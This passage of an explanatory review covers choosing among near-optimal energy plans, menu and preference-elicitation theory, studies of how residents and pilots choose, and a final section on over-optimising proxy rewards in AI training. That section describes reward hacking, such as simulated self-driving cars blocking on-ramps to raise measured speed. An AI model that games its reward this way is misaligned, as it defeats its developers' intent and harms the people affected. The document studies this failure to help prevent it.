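No plan was in everybody's top 10%. The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th for each person, so everyone had dozens of plans that suited them better, but it still beat more than two thirds of the alternatives for every person. The benefit of the near-optimal plans came from being able to find the ones that suited a person better than the cheapest plan.

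The ranking was more useful for individual technologies than for whole plans. Across all 691 plans, almost every technology could vary over its full range, which gave the university little guidance. In each person's top 10% of plans, two heat sources always ran at full capacity: a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre. The geothermal plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, and it does well on the environmental attributes. The university could therefore commit to both sources before settling anything else.

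People disagreed mainly about whether the rest of the heat should come from electricity or biomass. Two people who worried about volatile energy prices preferred plans with few electric heat pumps. Another, whose best plans relied much more on biomethane boilers, cared a lot about investment costs, and these boilers are cheap to install. People with similar rankings did not generally come from the same part of the university, so inviting one representative from each department might have missed this division.

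These rankings are predictions from people's stated weights; nobody looked through the 691 plans and chose one. One participant declined to weight the environmental attributes, explaining that long professional experience made general statements difficult, and the analysis grouped this person with another who gave the environment little weight. In the interviews, several people also named the technical reliability of the system as an important objective, but the model never included it, so it affected neither the search nor the ranking.

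### What a menu is worth

Both studies produce hundreds of plans, and most people will look at only a few. Decision theory offers a way to choose those few. Let u(x) be the *utility* of option x, a number for how much the person wants it. The analyst doesn't know the person's taste, but can assign probabilities to the tastes they might have. If the person always picks the option they like best, the value of a menu S is

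V(S) = E[ the largest u(x) among the options x in S ],

where E means the average over the possible tastes, weighted by their probabilities.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, illustrate this with a shop that sells laptops. A customer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a traveller, who cares only about battery life. One specialised laptop scores 1 for speed and 0.05 for battery life, and another has these scores reversed. There are also two compromises, one with 0.6 for speed and 0.5 for battery life and the other with 0.5 and 0.6. If the shop can show only one laptop, it should show a compromise, which is worth 0.55 on average against 0.525 for a specialised one. With two places on the menu, the answer changes:

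| Menu | Utility for an editor | Utility for a traveller | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faster compromise, twice | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Both compromises | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The faster compromise and the long-battery laptop | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Both specialised laptops | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best menu contains neither of the laptops that are best on their own. The options with the highest average scores usually make a poor menu because they tend to suit the same people. A compromise may not deserve a place either. Suppose a third of customers want speed and battery life almost equally. Adding a compromise as a third option hardly helps, because these customers like the long-battery laptop nearly as much. Both the pair and the trio are worth about 0.85.

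Options count as different here if different people would want them, whereas MGA searches for options that differ in what gets built. A plan that appeals to nobody adds no value to the menu, however much it differs from the others.

The formula describes one person choosing for themselves. If an office of editors and travellers has to buy the same laptop for everyone, either specialised model is worth only 0.525 per person, and a compromise would be better. A country choosing an energy system is more like the office, so Lombardi and Pfenninger had good reason to count designs that do well on all five wishes together.

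### The best menu is also the best question

A person's choice from a menu also reveals something about their taste, which the planner can use to find better options. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that when people choose accurately, the menu with the highest value for a given number of options is also the best question to ask. The planner therefore doesn't need to include poor options just because they would be revealing.

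A menu's value as a question is the expected utility of the recommendation that follows the person's choice. After the person picks an option, the analyst updates the probabilities and recommends whatever now looks best, whether or not it was on the menu. The value of the question is never lower than the value of the menu itself, because the analyst could always recommend the option the person picked.

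The proof shows that the best menu is worth at least as much as any question. Replacing each of a question's options with the recommendation that would follow if the person picked it gives a menu of at most the same length. Someone choosing from this menu can always take the recommendation that their answer would have led to, and may find something better. The new menu is therefore worth at least as much as the question, and so is the best menu.

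In the laptop shop example, the two compromise laptops are worth only 0.6 as a menu but 1, the maximum, as a question. An editor picks the faster one and a traveller picks the one with the longer battery life, so the shop can then recommend the right specialised laptop. Replacing each compromise with the laptop the shop would recommend after that choice gives a menu worth 1. The example also shows that the theorem works in only one direction, since an excellent question can be a poor menu.

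In practice, planners can use the same menus to learn people's preferences and to reach a decision, so people can stop at any point and keep what they have picked. But the theorem covers only the next question. If planners know they will ask five questions, a different first menu might lead to a better result after the fifth.

### Finding a good menu quickly

Checking every possible menu soon becomes impractical, since the 691 Bochum plans alone give more than a trillion menus of five. A *greedy* search starts with the best single option and keeps adding whichever option raises the menu's value most. Adding an option to a menu never raises its value by more than adding the same option to a shorter version of that menu would. Viappiani and Boutilier use this property to show that a greedy menu of k options is worth at least 1 − ((k − 1)/k)^k of the best possible one. This guarantee is 75%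 for two options and falls towards 63% for long menus. In the laptop shop, greedy search picks a compromise first and can't take it back, so it ends with a menu worth 0.8, or 80% of the best.

The replacement step from the proof can repair this. Applied to the greedy pair, it immediately gives the two specialised laptops. Repeating the step until nothing changes is also a fast search method, although it can get stuck. For example, if the menu shows the same compromise laptop twice, the person's choice provides no information and the step returns that laptop again. For a set of 506 options, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports times of two weeks to find the best question exactly, two days to find the best menu exactly, about a second for greedy search and a twentieth of a second for repeated replacement.

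People also make mistakes. If every option other than the best has the same small chance of being picked by accident, the theorem still holds, provided that the menu may be shorter than the maximum length. It is more realistic to assume that people confuse options more often when they like them almost equally. The best menu may then no longer be the best question, but the shortfall is limited because people rarely make large mistakes and lose little utility from small ones. For two options, the shortfall is at most 0.279/γ, where γ now measures how sharply the person distinguishes between options. On a utility scale from 0 to 1 with γ at 5, that is less than 0.06, and the limit rises with menu length to about 0.22 for ten options. When Viappiani and Boutilier simulated such mistakes with a list of 187 rental homes, the value of the greedy menu peaked at eight options and then slowly declined.

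Later work extended these ideas to options that vary continuously, like the town's mixes of wind and solar. *qEUBO* (Astudillo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) chooses the menu that maximises the expected utility of its best option, and shows that this is the best choice when answers are accurate and only one question remains. In tests with error-prone answers, the method beat its competitors on all but one problem, and menus of four led to good options in fewer questions than menus of two. A popular rival method did well early but then stalled, because it became less likely to show the current favourite again. Comparing the favourite with a new option is the main way to find out whether the new one is better, so a second menu should normally include the winner of the first. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for the value of one more question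 when each question offers two options and answers are error-prone. Choosing questions by this formula often beats earlier methods, though the paper also presents a case where it has clear limitations.

### Tastes that nobody listed

An analyst could apply the same theory to Bochum by treating the 11 sets of preferences as 11 possible tastes and choosing the small set of plans with the highest expected best score. This would probably produce a shorter and more relevant menu than an even spread over the near-optimal set, but neither energy study tried it, so we don't know how well it would work.

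But the calculation can only include tastes that the analyst has thought of. In the laptop shop, a customer who wants a quiet fan matches none of the listed tastes, and the best menu for editors and travellers may offer two noisy machines. At Bochum, all 11 sets of scores leave out reliability, so a plan would not score higher for being more reliable. A search for plans that differ in their decisions needs no list of tastes, and it might include a reliable system or a quiet laptop by luck. Planners who suspect that their list is incomplete could therefore fill most of the menu by expected value and reserve one or two places for plans with different decisions.

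## What do people choose when they see the alternatives?

Offering people several good options only helps if they choose well among them, and few studies have tested whether they do. Lombardi and Pfenninger simulated the choosers in their Portuguese experiment, and Bergup and colleagues calculated the Bochum rankings from people's stated weights. The studies of real people choosing suggest that how planners present the options can matter as much as the options themselves.

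### Different options or near copies

MGA is based on the assumption that a few different options help people more than a set of similar ones. Brill, Flach and colleagues (1990) tested this in *MGA* and reported experimental evidence that people working with a computer decide better when they see a few different alternatives than when they see similar ones. Planners can easily end up with similar alternatives if they only vary a model's inputs slightly. In the town, small changes in the price of wind still produce the all-wind plan, which gives residents no way to act on their dislike of noise.

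The 1990 comparison was about variety, so it doesn't show how many different options people can handle. There is some evidence that hundreds are too many. Bergup and colleagues describe a 2025 project by Esser and colleagues in which stakeholders helped make an energy model realistic, but then found the large set of alternatives difficult to interpret. The number of plans may not have been the only problem, because Esser and colleagues described the plans mainly by their technologies. People may struggle to compare even five plans if they see only capacities in megawatts.

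### What residents of Longyearbyen chose

In 2024, researchers let 126 residents of Longyearbyen, the main settlement on the Arctic islands of Svalbard, use sliders to explore 56,050 precomputed energy systems for their town. These systems could cost up to 125% more than the optimum, whereas energy modellers mostly allow 2% to 20%. Residents chose designs that cost on average 81% more than the optimum (median 91%). But when the researchers asked directly how much extra cost people would accept, the average answer was 26% and the median 15%.

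A planner would draw opposite conclusions from these two results. If the slider choices show what people want, a 20% slack would have left out the preferred designs of at least half the residents. If the direct answers show what they want, a 20% slack is already more than at least half of them would pay.

One explanation is that people exploring designs can see what the extra money buys, while a question about extra cost mentions only the sacrifice. However, people don't always accept such high costs when the benefits are named. *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?* (Trutnevyte, 2016) cites interviews in Switzerland in which various stakeholders accepted 30% higher total costs if the system met other goals, such as protecting the environment or energy independence. That figure is much closer to what the Longyearbyen participants said when asked directly than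 to what they chose with the sliders, although the Swiss stakeholders weren't spending real money either.

Residents may also have misread the costs. The total cost of an energy system differs from a household bill, and some people may have expected the government to pay most of it. Others may have given little attention to the cost while adjusting the technologies they cared about.

The third possibility is that the tool itself led people to expensive designs, simply because a wide near-optimal set contains more of them. Suppose that people can vary two decisions independently, and that each adds to the cost in proportion to how far it moves from the cheapest design. The available designs then form a triangle with the cheapest at one corner. A triangle half as tall has a quarter of the area, so three quarters of the designs are in the more expensive half of the cost range. More generally,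 with d decisions and a ceiling of 125%, the share of designs that cost at most t% extra is

(t/125)^d.

Someone who ignored cost and picked a design at random would therefore tend to land near the ceiling:

| | Average extra cost | Median extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, one decision | 63% | 63% |
| Random choice, two decisions | 83% | 88% |
| Random choice, three decisions | 94% | 99% |
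| Random choice, five decisions | 104% | 109% |
| Longyearbyen residents | 81% | 91% |

The residents' results are close to those of a random choice with two decisions. This doesn't mean that they chose at random, because a real energy system has other constraints that change the shape of the set, and people may have had good reasons for the designs they picked. But people who ignored cost could have produced similar figures, so the figures alone are not evidence that residents were willing to pay nearly double.

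Further tests could separate the explanations. If researchers gave half the residents a tool with a ceiling of 50% and their choices fell in proportion, the tool probably caused the original choices. If residents changed their minds after comparing their chosen design with the cheapest one, with both costs shown as yearly household bills, they probably misread the costs the first time. Choices that survived both tests would be much better evidence of unmodelled values.

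Even then, it would be hard to tell which values people were paying for. Bergup and colleagues point out that the researchers chose the performance measures instead of asking residents what mattered to them, and inferred preferences mainly from the technologies people chose.

### What the UK actually built

Historical spending avoids the problem of hypothetical answers, because somebody had to pay for what was built. Trutnevyte compared the UK's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with the cheapest system a model could find for the same period. The model used historical demand and, as far as records allowed, historical costs. This removed most of the doubt about the model's inputs, so any gap between the two systems would mostly come from the model's assumption that a country minimises cost.

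The real system cost 16% more than the optimum over the whole period when the model discounted future costs by 3.5% a year, and 12% more when it discounted them by 8%. Trutnevyte then ran the model 500 times at each rate, randomly varying the costs, demand and technical data. The extra cost was 13% to 23% at the lower rate and 9% to 17% at the higher one.

The actual spending of 9% to 23% above the optimum is a poor guide to how much slack to allow, because a country can overspend without preferring what it gets. Some of the extra cost came from not knowing the future. The model's inputs included the rise in gas prices after 2000 and the fall in demand after the 2008 crisis. Real investors didn't know about either in advance, so they built more gas plants in the 1990s than the model's plan included, and more capacity of all kinds after 2008. In the town example, planners might build all solar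 because they wrongly expect its price to fall. The town would then spend 5% more than necessary, but the overspend would not be evidence of whether residents mind the noise of turbines.

Some of the deviation did reflect objectives that the model left out. After 2005, climate policy led the UK to build more renewable power, which the model did not select because it was expensive. In the 1990s, the regulator wanted new companies to compete with the coal generators, so it let regional electricity companies pass the cost of power from new gas plants on to their customers, despite evidence that the new plants could be more expensive than the ones they replaced. The decision to pay more for competition was deliberate, but it was made by the regulator rather than by the customers who paid.

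Nobody chose the energy system as a whole, either. Trutnevyte notes that many suppliers and consumers with different interests shape it, while the model assumes a single planner acting for society. Each company could have minimised its own costs and still contributed to a total system cost well above the minimum.

The model's optimum is also uncertain. The model left out the costs of air pollution and long-term nuclear waste storage. Including these costs would have made its optimal mix of coal and nuclear power less attractive. It also left out the transmission network. Trutnevyte took operating and maintenance costs from studies published in the 2000s because hardly any historical data existed. Researchers have since applied the same modelling framework to 31 European countries over 1990 to 2019, partly to test whether features such as price-sensitive demand make these models more accurate.

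The UK result is still a useful warning about narrow searches, because in this model a 5% slack would have excluded the path the country actually took. A wide slack can include that path, but doesn't make a search likely to find it. Trutnevyte generated 500 alternatives with slacks of 23% and 17%, set to match the largest deviations found. The capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear power and imports each varied by 10 to 40 gigawatts. Trutnevyte concluded that one of the sampled plans would match the real system only by luck, and that the set was more useful for showing how much or how little of each technology was possible.

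### Thirty pilots and a suggested route

So far, the people choosing had no recommendation to follow. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, studied what happens when a computer proposes a plan. They asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of flying experience, to change a flight's route because of bad weather. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning program, with ten pilots per version:

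- In the *sketching* version, pilots drew their own routes on a map, and the program calculated details such as fuel and arrival time.
- The *constraints* version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits.
- The *automatic* version had all of these tools, but also displayed a suggested route at the start, which avoided all forecast turbulence and rain.

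All the pilots had the same weather data and worked through the same four cases in the same order. Pilots using the automatic version could still draw their own route or ask for others instead of accepting the one it gave.

| What the pilots did | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: explored more than one route in detail | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Case 2: chose the less efficient southern route | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
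| Case 3: explored more than one type of route in detail | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: chose the northern route | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the first case, the program sensibly chose a route north of a storm, but the route turned south close to where the storm was forecast to be. Most pilots who drew their own route noticed this, because they had to zoom in on the point where the routes divided. Six of the ten chose a route further north, in case the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked only at the national map, where the computed route seemed fine.

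The second case showed the benefit of computer help. Routes north and south of the storm were nearly the same length, but the southern route had headwinds, so it used about 3% more fuel and took about 8 minutes longer. Three pilots in the sketching group never looked at the wind map. Nearly everyone with access to computed routes chose the northern one.

Smith and colleagues designed the third case so that the automatic suggestion would be poor. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily have merged. The constraints tool found a better route to the west if pilots allowed light turbulence and rain. Four of the ten pilots in the automatic group accepted the eastern route, compared with one of ten in the sketching group.

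Ten pilots per group are too few to support Smith and colleagues' claim that the design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. If five of the twenty pilots would have chosen the eastern route with either version, random assignment would split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time.

The pilots' comments are more informative than the counts. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group explored another type of route, more than in either of the other groups. But several rejected the western route because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight, then returned to the suggested route, which they examined less critically. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. Smith and colleagues therefore don't accept overreliance on the computer as a sufficient explanation. These pilots looked at alternatives, but they treated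 the suggested route as the default, to be replaced only by a route with no obvious fault.

Leaving people to plan the whole route themselves isn't reliable either. The one pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route had no suggestion to work from, picked one point at a time and never compared the whole route with a western one. Another pilot flew so far east around the storms that the plane used 24% more fuel than on the western route.

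The fourth case comes closest to the situation MGA is meant for. The northern route was the most efficient, but the storm was moving slowly towards it. The southern route used about 2% more fuel and was more likely to stay clear of the storm. Across all three versions, 17 pilots went north, 10 went south and three stayed on the original course. Smith and colleagues say there was no objective way to decide who was right, since pilots can differ in what they value and what they expect the weather to do. A program that minimised fuel and showed only its best answer would have hidden the southern route, which a third of these experienced pilots chose.

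### Setting the slack and presenting the menu

These studies don't support a single value for the slack. The direct answers in Longyearbyen and the Swiss interviews suggest that many people would consider plans costing 15% to 30% more, while the UK comparison suggests that a limit of a few per cent can exclude what a country ends up building. Planners can reasonably search with a slack of 20% or 30%, since nobody can choose a plan the search excluded. But a wider slack raises the most a careless chooser can lose on the modelled cost. In the town, this maximum loss is 5 with a slack of 5% and 125 with Longyearbyen's ceiling.

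Planners can reduce this risk by searching widely but showing only a few of the plans they find. The menu could include the cheapest plan and good alternatives that cost, say, 5%, 15% and 30% more, and give each cost as a yearly household bill too. Residents would then have to decide whether each increase is worth paying, a decision they can easily avoid when moving a slider. The planners can lower the cost limit if nobody wants the 30% plans, but should search above it if many people do.

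The evidence for variety is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of options, since none of these studies compared menus of different sizes, such as three, six and twelve plans. A handful is a sensible starting point, because people found large sets hard to interpret and simulated renters did best with about eight options. In their study of pilots, Smith and colleagues propose choosing the options by having a program compute the best route of each type, such as the best one north of a storm and the best one south of it. The pilot would then compare them. They didn't test this proposal, and they warn that people might still fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

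Whether to mark one option as recommended depends on how often the recommendation is poor and how much harm it does. The pilot study allows a rough calculation. When the computed route was good, the automatic version prevented four in ten pilots from making a small mistake. When it was poor, three more in ten accepted it. If q is the share of cases in which the recommendation is poor, a is the cost of the small mistake and b is the harm from accepting a poor plan, recommending one option helps on average when

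0.4 × (1 − q) × a > 0.3 × q × b.

If the two errors are equally harmful, recommending a plan helps as long as fewer than about 57% of recommendations are poor. If accepting a poor plan is 100 times worse than the other error, the limit falls to about 1.3%. The difference might be that large when the smaller error uses 3% more fuel and the larger one is flying into a thunderstorm. These percentages are only illustrative because they come from so few pilots, but the limit would be low whenever accepting a poor plan does far more harm than the other error.

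Planners who use MGA suspect that their model omits something important, so they have little reason to expect the plan it ranks first to be especially reliable. They can still tell residents which plan is cheapest, which needs the least land and which has the fewest turbines near houses. Residents need those facts, and stating them doesn't imply that the model has found the right answer.

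## How does optimising a proxy reward go wrong?

A planner's cost function is usually a formula that somebody wrote. AI developers often can't write such a formula, because nobody can say exactly what makes a summary good or an explanation clear. Instead, they train a second model to predict human judgements and use its output as the proxy reward. Like a cost function, this proxy can leave things out, but it can also contain errors that no designer chose or noticed.

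### From human judgements to a score

To build such a *reward model*, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the choices. The usual formula for the probability that someone prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If answer 1 scores one point higher, the predicted probability is 73%.

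Developers can then use the score in two ways. With reinforcement learning, they adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With *best-of-n sampling*, they leave the policy alone, have it write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either way, the system's behaviour moves away from the reference policy. Researchers usually measure this distance with the *KL divergence*,

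D = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from the new policy,

where π(y) is the probability of an answer under the new policy and π₀(y) its probability under the reference policy. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula for D is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 for the best of four answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

### The gold score rises and then falls

Measuring over-optimisation with real people is expensive, because they have to judge new answers at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised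 a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the distance D, they found that the gain in gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the initial benefit and β describes how quickly it fades. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000.

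Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the benefit faded more slowly. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Penalising distance from the reference policy, a standard precaution, worked like stopping the training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings. The experiment also leaves out errors that arise because real people sometimes prefer answers that only appear to be what they want.

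The original study had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, provide one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the policy may move a distance of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

The distance developers can usefully allow therefore depends on how many comparisons they have collected. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation. Extra data has a limited effect, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

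Aouad and colleagues tested the data part of this formula over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy they found the n that gave the highest gold score. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy, however, the tests could not distinguish √log M from log M. The study selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. It did not test the formula on a policy trained by reinforcement learning or on human labels.

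The formula also levels off instead of falling. It gives a limit on what a given amount of data can achieve, but doesn't explain why further optimisation makes things worse. The explanation depends on the kind of error in the proxy, and a remedy for one kind can be useless against another.

### An objective left out

A missing objective is the kind of error closest to the planners' problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses it using the example of a system that recommends content. The system's designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true objective is the sum of these four quantities, but attention and screen space are limited, so the sum of the four quantities' squares can't exceed 100. The designers can't easily measure diversity or well-being, so the proxy includes only revenue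 and engagement.

Suppose the system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because the system has neglected revenue and engagement. Past the midpoint, each further gain in revenue and engagement does more harm, by reducing diversity and well-being, than good. The proxy stays the same throughout and measures revenue and engagement accurately.

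Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. This need not be disastrous if the minimum is tolerable. But the loss can be arbitrarily large if a missing attribute can fall far enough and if keeping the true reward above a fixed level limits how far each attribute can rise or fall.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the proxy can't represent the missing attribute. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly updating the proxy can help. In the example, the designers could switch to rewarding diversity and well-being once these dropped to 5.

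Including every attribute isn't always enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last setting makes two trains crash. A proxy could match the first three values exactly but give the crash a value of 1, so maximising it would cause the crash. Twenty such switches have more than a million possible settings, and one badly wrong value could be enough to cause the same failure.

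This proves that such a proxy can pass a demanding test of agreement, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues take the result as a reason to limit optimisation, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random from the highest-scoring actions.

### Lucky errors

A proxy can include everything that matters and still be noisy. Someone who picks the option with the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one whose error happened to be favourable. In the town's case, the plan that looks cheapest is likely to be one whose costs the planners underestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates of their value have independent errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the person choosing should expect to be disappointed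 by that amount.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the idea to language-model systems that generate changes to themselves and keep those that test best. On a fresh set of tests, the expected overstatement is

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the spread of the measured gains, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average of the highest of that many standard normal draws. For three options, κ is 0.85. For 1,000 options it is about 3.2. If half the variance is real, the best of 1,000 will appear to be 3.2σ better than average and will actually be 1.6σ better.

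Lucky errors therefore make a result worse than its proxy score suggests, but not necessarily bad. Gao and colleagues show that if true scores are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Such noise can't explain why the gold score fell in their experiment. They attribute the fall mainly to mistakes the reward model makes when it scores answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, it might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

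Noise can still do harm when developers test changes that are mostly bad. Suppose a change makes a system worse by 1 point and the test's error has a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the apparent gain will average about half a point.

The natural remedies are to collect more judgements, score the winner again with fresh ones, or adjust the estimates. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which pulls extreme estimates back towards what was expected beforehand. Aouad and colleagues build this adjustment into the proxy they use in their proofs, so its expected score equals the expected true score and over-optimisation does not occur.

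Fresh data only helps if it covers the options that the optimiser chooses. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate on average and passes a test on held-back data, yet predicts a benefit that is entirely illusory. The held-back data comes from the same common cases as the training data, while the optimiser picks a rare case where the model is wrong.

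### Rare answers with enormous errors

Some errors in a proxy reward are so large that a tiny number of answers can dominate the average score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether penalising distance from the reference policy protects against these errors. Whether it does depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The probability of an extreme error shrinks at least exponentially with its size in a *light-tailed* distribution, and more slowly than any exponential in a *heavy-tailed* one.

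Suppose that the reference policy gives an answer with an error above t with probability 1/t², which is heavy-tailed, or e^−t, which is light-tailed. A new policy gives such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. This raises the average proxy score by at least about 10, but the distance required is very different:

| Size of error, t | Share of answers affected | Distance with a heavy tail | Distance with a light tail |
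|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, the policy can gain the same proxy reward by exploiting larger errors less often. This barely moves it from the reference policy, so a penalty on that distance can't prevent it. Nearly all the answers stay the same, so the system is no better than the reference policy despite its excellent score. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. The name is slightly misleading, because they show that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it does damage.

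An upper limit on the reward prevents this failure. A distance penalty also works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and relaxing the penalty then keeps improving the true results. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably aren't independent of true quality in practice.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores that looked close to normally distributed. In one of the models, they searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that used their best find 1% of the time would have moved a distance of about 13 and raised its average score by less than 0.03. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and had to create heavy tails artificially for its experiments. Heavy tails are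 therefore a reason to be careful with new kinds of reward, but probably not the cause of most over-optimisation so far.

### Five outputs and two proxies

Rewards with an upper limit can still fail badly, as Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, illustrates with five possible outputs and two proxies, all scored from 0 to 1:

| Output | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
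|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is nearly right about the common outputs and badly wrong about two rare ones. Proxy B is badly wrong about the most common output. The average true reward under the reference policy is 0.3085.

The most flexible method that Wahi considers multiplies each output's probability by e raised to λ times its proxy score, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A larger λ means stronger optimisation. With proxy A:

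| λ | Share of c | Share of d and e | Average proxy score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 4% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 55% | 31% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 20% | 80% | 0.92 | 0.40 |

At first, most of the probability moves from the worthless output a to the excellent output c, and the average true reward peaks at about 0.666. With stronger optimisation, probability shifts from c to d and e, which score slightly higher on the proxy. By λ = 20 the true reward has dropped to 0.398, which is still better than the reference policy but loses three quarters of the gain. Best-of-n sampling shows the same rise and a larger fall. Its true reward peaks at 0.68 with 8 samples, is below the starting point with 90, and approaches 0.1 as e is selected almost every time.

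With proxy B, both of these methods reduce the true reward from the start, because they favour the common and worthless output a. Wahi also tests a much more restricted method as a stand-in for changing a system's prompt. This method can shift the probabilities only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. The restriction helps with proxy A, where it keeps the method from concentrating on e and the true reward ends at 0.603, but with proxy B the method puts 92% of the probability on a, and the true reward falls to about 0.042.

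Distance from the reference policy would be a misleading guide here. The best flexible policy under proxy A is at a distance of about 1.15, while the ruinous restricted policy under proxy B is at 0.44. A limit of 0.5 would have ruled out the good policy and allowed the bad one. Wahi chose the numbers to make this possible, so they show that a small change in behaviour can be unsafe, but not how often real reward models resemble proxy B.

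### Why a good correlation breaks down

Developers would probably reject proxy B after looking at a few ordinary outputs, because it gives a high score to a worthless answer that appears half the time. Proxy A's flaw is harder to spot. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a definition that separates the two cases. They call a score a *correlated proxy* if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the reference policy.

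Under the reference policy, proxy A's correlation with the true reward is about 0.93 and proxy B's is about −0.43, so proxy B is not a correlated proxy. Although proxy A correlates strongly, optimising it fully leads to output e and a true reward of 0.1, well below the reference policy's.

The correlation breaks down because it weights each output by how often the policy produces it. The reference policy produces d and e only 4% of the time, so the proxy's errors on them barely affect the 0.93. Under the policy at λ = 20, which produces them 80% of the time, the correlation is about −0.99. The scores of the individual outputs have not changed, but optimisation has moved most of the probability away from the outputs on which the two rewards agreed.

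Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood sugar control, in a small grid world and in language-model training. In every case the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible reference policy, but optimising it without restraint gave a worse result than that policy. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic moved faster on the motorway while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward, based on total commuting time, was about 25 times worse than under the reference policy.

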